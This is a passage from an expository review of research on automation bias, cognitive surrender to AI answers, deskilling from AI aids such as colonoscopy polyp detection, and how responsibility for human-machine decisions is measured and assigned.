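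The training did not make physicians immune to automation bias. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because all the physicians had received it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference between the groups may come from help that only one of them received. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested warning cues as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

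### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose that generative AI can lead to what they call cognitive surrender, which is broader than automation bias. Someone who surrenders adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the problem, whereas someone who uses a calculator hands over one step and continues to reason.

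In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A group of 121 participants worked alone, and the other 238 could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

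People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. Those with access to the AI were right 71.0% of the time when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to a wrong AI therefore raised the error rate by 14.3 percentage points, while access to a correct one lowered it by 25.2. The comparison with people working alone shows that the whole 39.5-point gap between the two AI conditions should not be attributed to automation bias.

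Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the AI's influence because many participants would have given the same tempting wrong answers without it. Access to the AI also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

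It is unclear whether cognitive surrender is distinct from automation bias. Shaw and Nave recorded what people answered and how confident they were, but not how they reasoned. The AI gave a short explanation with each answer, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in these data as someone who copied the answer without thinking. The experiments show that wrong AI answers mislead people, and surrender is one possible explanation.

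### Why people rely too much

People may rely on a machine to save effort. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, with errors in some. About half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one.

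Participants with the extra work made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, rather than worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That reluctance would still be harmful on the pipeline, where a missed crack does far more harm than a needless repair.

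Reduced effort does not fully explain automation bias. In Skitka's study, students with the automated aid reported trying just as hard as those without it, and did not find the work any easier.

A second explanation is learned trust. People who have seen a machine get many answers right have reason to check it less. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Although a more accurate machine gives fewer wrong answers, its users may be more likely to follow each one.

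However, people can rely too much on a machine without overestimating it. Skitka's students believed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Beck and colleagues also tried to shape first impressions by making the first three figures all correct or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust.

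General attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about them. Those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Neither study changed anyone's attitude, so something else about sceptical people might explain their better results.

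Rare errors can also escape attention because people see so few of them. If 1 in 500 unmarked welds is cracked, an engineer who carefully examines 300 unmarked images a day will find no cracks on about 55% of days. After a week of this, it is easy to pass the next image without really looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. But people can miss frequent errors too, as they did with Shaw and Nave's AI, which was wrong about half the time.

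Finally, people may treat the machine as a colleague who shares the responsibility, and do less because someone else seems to be watching. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another simulation, two-person crews were as biased as people flying alone. The crew members may have relied on each other as well as on the aid, or both may have relied only on the aid.

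Accountability had less effect in Mosier and colleagues' study of professional pilots. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference, although those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with. Accountability can backfire if it covers only one kind of mistake, as in Woods's double bind, where the engineer fears blame only for overruling a warning.

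Studies of financial incentives also disagree. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but since the bonus alone made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' study, the results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

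### Expertise, workload and stated confidence

Experts' knowledge helps them spot a machine's errors, but it only partly protects them from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

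| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Like the trial with 44 physicians, the study compared ratings made after correct suggestions with ratings made after wrong ones, so the fall in accuracy includes any help that the correct suggestions gave.

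Expertise may not protect people from automation bias when the task is unfamiliar. DHInsights reports experiments in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing an AI's classification errors. In one, the doctors failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, although patients recovered just as often without it.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone was 26 or younger and had attended university. They had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

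In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. A separate analysis looked at rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task. There, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military education may be one reason for the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely above guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and the adjustment may not fully account for that difference in skill. The cadets had also probably used AI much more, since they took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

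Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate people's resistance. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public are about what we would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did, the "rejections" include many people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

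A better test of aversion is whether people take the same advice more readily from a person, and neither group did. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Stated confidence in the adviser affected the cadets more than the source of the advice did. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the description said that the adviser had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it said that testing was still going on. The public switched about equally often either way. Paying attention to such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but it means that a supplier who exaggerates a product's testing can influence careful users more than careless ones.

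In these experiments, interruptions, complex cases and time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. In the prescribing experiment, students acted on false alarms in 53.5% of simple cases with interruptions and 51.7% of complex cases, compared with 65.8% of simple cases without interruptions. Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The limit made them less accurate when they worked alone, but when they consulted an AI that was wrong, they followed it about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Both experiments tested brief pressure, and its effects may differ from those of working the last hour of a long shift.

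The studies may disagree partly because participants saw the advice at different times. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they rated the image. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

### What short cases leave out

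Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Written cases allow a fair comparison because everyone gets the same facts and the researchers know the right answer. But they also remove many of the ways doctors catch mistakes with real patients, such as asking another question, repeating a test, calling a colleague or seeing the patient again when the treatment doesn't work.

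Other differences could make the bias worse in daily practice. Researchers usually need several errors per participant to measure the bias, so they included errors in three of six cases for the physicians and 12 of 40 for the radiologists. Hospital staff would soon stop trusting a system that failed so often. If a real system fails once in 500 cases, its users may check much less, and a trial with six cases cannot show how much less. Participants in a trial also know that someone is studying their answers, which may make them more careful.

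Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who had not. A program could tell the two sets apart little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

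The result is reassuring but does not rule out automation bias, because the notes would also look alike if physicians had copied a chatbot that usually wrote what they would have written themselves. To detect the bias, the researchers would have to compare the treatment of patients whom the chatbot assessed wrongly with that of similar patients whose physicians had no chatbot. Even that would measure reliance only over the length of the trial. An engineer who has worked with the same software for ten years may have become worse at recognising cracks that the software misses.

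## Deskilling and the ability to check the machine

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. Automation bias can mislead people on their first day with a new system, but deskilling takes time, and it shows when they have to work without the system or catch its mistakes. The best-known account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms.

### Bainbridge's argument

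Bainbridge described designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. Designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator has to do the rest. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. Someone who ran a plant by hand for years but has since only watched it may therefore control it no better than an inexperienced operator.

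Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves and what it is doing at that moment. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who responds to a sudden alarm has no time for that.

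Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than average. But the more reliable the automation is, the less they practise. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it becomes too large to control.

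Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought operators could at most judge whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable overall.

Parts of this argument apply only to some kinds of work. Bainbridge recommends that a plant shut down automatically if it can do so simply and cheaply, and then nobody needs to take over in a hurry. The pipeline engineer doesn't need to hurry either, but still has to recognise cracks, and gets less practice at it if the software handles most of the images.

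### Three ways to do worse without the aid

People may do badly without an aid because they have lost a skill, because they never acquired it, or because they miss a cue they have come to expect. An engineer who used to find 90 of 100 cracks in test images, but finds only 75 unaided after five years of using crack-detection software, may have lost skill. A trainee who has always worked with the software may also find 75 without it, but because they never acquired the skill. A third engineer may do badly on the first morning without the software because they are waiting for a coloured box to appear around each crack, then return to normal by the afternoon.

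All three could get the same score on a single test without the software, but they need different help. The first engineer needs renewed practice, the trainee needs teaching, and the third engineer needs a few hours of work without the software. Bainbridge worried about people like the trainee too. She thought the former manual operators who watched the automated plants of her day relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

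### What to measure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a quantity they call the skilling effect. For a group of people at time t, it is

skilling effect = average result at t if they used the aid until t and then lost it − average result at t if they had never used it.

A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive value suggests that people learned something lasting from the aid. Researchers cannot observe both results for the same person, so they have to compare similar groups, ideally ones formed at random.

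The second term distinguishes this from a before-and-after comparison of the same people. Suppose two groups of new engineers take a test with 100 cracked welds, and only one group then uses the software.

| Cracks found without software | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who used the software during the year | 80 | 82 |
| Engineers who never used it | 80 | 88 |

The engineers who used the software improved by two cracks, but they would probably have improved by eight without it, so the skilling effect is −6. A before-and-after comparison would show only the improvement and suggest that the software did no harm. Wang and Baiocchi call any negative value "deskilling", so the term includes people who learn less than they would have without the software, as well as people who lose an ability.

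A before-and-after comparison can also make an aid look harmful when it isn't. If the second test used fainter cracks, both groups might score 74, which would look like a loss of six cracks even though the skilling effect was zero. Wang and Baiocchi mention that people's experience, the cases they see and the conditions they work under can change over time for reasons unrelated to the aid.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the skilling effect with a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at randomly assigned times. Researchers can then compare people who have just lost the aid with people who have never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

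### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, including adenomas, which can develop into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence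 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational. Its main comparison was between two periods, to which patients were not randomly assigned, and it had no group of doctors who never used AI. Some summaries call it randomised because it took place within a randomised trial, in which the date determined whether the AI was on.

The patients in the later period included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, which tends to mean fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection, but they could not adjust for everything. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been no busier overall, but the new patients may have had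 fewer adenomas.

The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, as Zhou (2025) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. If they spent less time in the second period, they would have found less even with their skills intact.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If they had merely come to expect the marks on the screen, they should have done at least as well as before with the marks there. Either they had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the difference, which was not statistically significant, was due to chance.

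Critics have also noted that other results did not clearly decline. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Margondai and colleagues consider this difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but the evidence seems weaker than they suggest. The average fell by about a fifth, similar to the fall in the detection rate, and advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

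Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

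For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their comparison in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also took part in the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
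| Colonoscopies compared | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| Finding counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while they used AI on others | After the AI had been removed |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | Experienced 26.7%, inexperienced 39.5% |
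| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to raise detection in both groups and the improvement to last. Detection rose significantly only among the inexperienced doctors, and after AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate, but their last group of patients was older and differed in other ways, and almost none of the gain remained after adjustment for these differences.

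The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Pedersen and colleagues propose that deskilling might be temporary, lasting only as long as doctors use AI on other days. In Norway, the experienced doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about four months after those in the AI phase. If their performance fell at first and recovered with practice, their average for the last phase might not show the drop.

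The Norwegian doctors may also have had less opportunity to become dependent on AI, since any who ignored it would have kept practising their own skills. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been unenthusiastic about it.

The outcomes differ too. An adenoma needs confirmation in a laboratory, while the Norwegian doctors estimated each polyp's size by eye. Their measure also left out polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who rely on AI mainly start to miss very small polyps, the Polish measure could detect the change and the Norwegian one could not. (The smallest polyps are also the least likely to become dangerous.)

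A result of "no significant change" does not rule out a fairly large one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is even more limited, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no group that never used AI. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, whose first and last colonoscopies in the study were about 17 months apart on average. If they would have improved over that time without AI, finishing where they started means they missed some learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

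The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Detection without AI did not decline after an AI system was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, the study lasted three years, so the doctors may have improved simply through experience.

### Experiments lasting minutes

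Randomised experiments supply the missing comparison group, but so far they have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems but lost access without warning for the last three. The other group worked without AI throughout.

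| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI, so 97% of that group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the other group. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

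Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so these results can't show the loss of an established skill. Participants without AI had just practised on the earlier problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, and those who used AI may have missed that practice. The AI users may also have become less willing to make an effort, as the skipping suggests. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved and lost nothing by skipping, so an engineer who has to sign for a weld has more reason to persist than they did.

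In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this gap may not mean that hints are safer. The 37 people who had access but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Neither group had help from the AI, so the difference between them probably reflects differences between the people.

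Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly, with 52 programmers who had to use a software library new to them. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, report that programmers with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors. Those who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand learned more than those who handed over the work. Because the library was new, the study is evidence about failing to acquire a skill.

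In Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. During the middle 20 minutes, two groups could give up a small part of their score to learn the position of one object, and one of these groups had to give up more than the other. The third group got no help. The researchers measured how many objects per minute people placed correctly without help before and after this period.

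| Help available | Average improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, so the experiment offers evidence only of slower learning, and that evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test. If help had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. All groups were about equally accurate at the end, though people who had received cheap help took longer. About 40% of those who could ask for help never did, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

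Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle period working unaided improved more, while the number of requests for help made no clear difference. This may be because people who ask early skip thinking that those who ask later have mostly done. But people chose when to ask, so those who kept trying may have been better learners to begin with.

### From minutes to years

These experiments show that help can reduce learning or effort within a single session, but they can't show how much skill an experienced engineer will lose over ten years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it larger or smaller.

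Aouad and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a tool could help in every short experiment and still do harm over many years. In their model, output depends on a worker's effort, skill and AI assistance, and effort builds skill. With reliable AI, workers of any given skill produce more as assistance increases. But they also put in less effort, so fewer of them reach high skill levels, and average output can eventually fall. To find out whether this happens in a real job, someone would have to measure how fast skills grow and fade there.

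Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer, and some of the best evidence on skills comes from them. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact. But the pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. The Polish researchers, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had reduced pilots' manual skills too. The results may depend on how often the pilots still flew by hand.

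If the 2014 result is typical, a test of manual flying alone could miss the more serious loss of skill, because a pilot might be able to fly by hand but be slow to realise that the autopilot has gone wrong. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade.

### When a lost skill matters

A lost skill may not matter if the aid is always available. Few people need to do long division by hand, for example. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. These findings are a good reason not to assume that every aid causes harm, although calculators make very few errors and schools continued to teach arithmetic.

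Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise one part of a task less and pay more attention to others. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

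Losing the automation is the easier problem when work can wait. If the weld software fails for a day, the company can delay the inspections, and many colonoscopies can wait too. An outage is much harder to handle in an aircraft, where somebody has to keep flying. Bainbridge also pointed out that an emergency may take away the computer displays that operators have learned to depend on, so they may lose that help when they most need it.

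Misleading output is a problem even if the software never stops working. Suppose a company inspects 10,000 welds a year, of which 200 are cracked. The software is unavailable for 1% of the welds and misses 5% of the cracks in the rest. Before deskilling, the engineer finds 80% of cracks when working alone and catches 40% of those the software misses. Deskilling lowers these rates to 70% and 30%.

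| | Cracks that depend on the engineer | Extra cracks missed after deskilling |
|---|---|---|
| Software unavailable | 2 | 0.2 |
| Software available but wrong | About 10 | About 1 |

Here the lost skill does about five times as much harm through unnoticed errors as through outages. More generally, if u is the share of cases without the software, m is the share of problems that it misses in the others, and d is the drop in the engineer's detection, the extra share of problems missed is

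d × [u + (1 − u) × m].

Errors matter more than outages if (1 − u) × m is larger than u. Outages would matter more for an excellent aid that often breaks down.

The same example also supports using the software. Without it, the engineer would miss 40 of the 200 cracks. With it, the company misses about six if the engineer keeps the skill and between seven and eight if the engineer loses some of it. Deskilling does harm here, but the harm is much smaller than the benefit of the software.

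Lost skills can also make it harder to find out whether an aid helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier colonoscopy trials. After AI was introduced in their own study, doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it, but less often than they had before its introduction. If AI had made them worse at working alone, a trial that compared only the later results would have overstated its benefit. Zhou replies that it is hard to support this explanation for the earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in each one had already used AI.

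The argument that a lost skill doesn't matter also assumes the aid will stay as good as it was. If the pipeline company starts buying a new type of steel, the software might miss half the cracks. An engineer who still recognises cracks, and still opens some of the unmarked images, could notice within a few weeks. Regular work without the software might preserve that ability in people who learned before it arrived, but a trainee who has only approved its results would first have to learn what a crack looks like.

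## Who is responsible for a shared decision

A trainee who has never learned to recognize a crack can still sign off on a weld. If the weld later leaks, the signature doesn't show how much the trainee influenced the decision, or whether the trainee, the company or anyone else deserves blame.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer proposed a formula for a person's causal share in a decision. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an engineer repairs welds with probability p, the entropy of the engineer's action is

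H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, so that anyone guessing the action might as well toss a coin, and 0 when the engineer always does the same thing. Let Z be the final action (repair or approve) and Y the software's output. The engineer's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who already knows the software's output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 100% if it gives no clue to the action.

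Suppose the software marks 200 of 1,000 welds as cracked, and compare two engineers.

| | Mostly follows the marks | Often departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked welds repaired | 95% | 70% |
| Unmarked welds repaired | 2% | 10% |
| Times the engineer overrules the software | 26 | 140 |
| Uncertainty about the action | 0.734 bits | 0.760 bits |
| Uncertainty left for someone who knows the marks | 0.170 bits | 0.551 bits |
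| Engineer's share | 23% | 73% |

The engineer who overruled the software on only 14% of welds can still have a 73% share because knowing the software's marks only modestly improves predictions of that engineer's decisions. Both engineers approve most welds, so guessing "approve" every time would be right about 78% of the time for either of them. Knowing the marks would raise that to 86% for this engineer, compared with 97% for the one who mostly follows them.

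To predict shares of responsibility, Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine by their sensitivity, which is how well each can tell one kind of case from the other. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from cracked welds and from sound ones, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an inspector with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69% of cracked welds and wrongly rejects 31% of sound ones. An inspector with a sensitivity of 2.3 catches 87% and wrongly rejects 13%.

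If the person makes the best possible use of the machine, has independent information and weighs errors as the machine's designers do, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person. The share is close to zero when the machine is three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives people little reason to change their minds. Being in the loop or on the loop makes no difference in this model, which ignores time.

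A person's share of the responsibility can rise when their values differ from those built into the machine. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, a person who requires more than ten times as much evidence before acting as the machine is set to require, or less than a tenth as much, has a share of 40% to 50%. An engineer who considers a missed crack far worse than the software's supplier assumed might be in this position, and would often overrule the software without being any better at finding cracks.

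*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged whether a rectangle came from a batch of short, intact items or a batch of long, defective ones, while a red or green light showed an automated system's verdict.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Best share | Actual share |
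|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model got the order roughly right, but when the system was good, the weaker students kept almost four times the share they should have. With the system's help they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, which is lower than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light. A company that required its engineers to have a large causal share could get more errors.

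### What the share leaves out

An engineer can have a share of 100% or 0% without inspecting anything. If the engineer ignores the images and tosses a coin for every weld, the share is 100%, because the marks don't help predict how the coin will land. The share is 0% for an engineer who always does the opposite of the mark, because anyone who knows the marks can predict every action.

A conscientious engineer can also have a low share. Suppose she studies every image before she sees the marks, and repairs 95% of the marked welds and 2% of the unmarked ones because she and the software are both good at finding cracks. Her share is 23%, the same as that of a colleague who looks only at the marks and occasionally goes against them. If the software had failed, she would have made the same decisions, while her colleague would have had no basis for deciding. The formula gives them the same share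 because it uses only the marks and the actions.

Douer and Meyer call the share a person's unique contribution, and in that sense 23% is correct, since most of her decisions matched what the software would have produced anyway. But the share is not evidence of how careful a person was.

The share is also an average over many welds, so it can't show how much an engineer contributed to one leak. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds two measures for a single past event: how much the person contributed to the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the person's action was. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compares what someone did with an alternative they had. By this comparison, the conscientious engineer and her colleague each contributed a lot to a leak if they approved the weld, because either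 could have sent it for repair.

An older model gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If three inspectors vote by majority and all approve a weld, one of the others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the weld is approved two to one, each of the two who approved it has a responsibility of 1. Douer and Meyer think this model is of limited use for designing automation because it applies to one known set of actions, while a designer has to plan for many possible cases.

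### The responsibility gap

Even when an engineer bears only a small share of the responsibility for a harm, the people who built, sold or bought the software may have been at fault. But in *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is to blame for harm caused by machines that learn.

He started from how people usually assign responsibility for a machine. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If someone burns down a house with a candle, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user expects candles to explode. Matthias's argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has five premises:

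1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its particular actions.
3. More and more often, nobody can supervise such a machine either, because it is too fast, has better information than a supervisor would, or works where no expert is available.
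4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
5. Society cannot do without these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Andreas Matthias concluded that we must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a small child.

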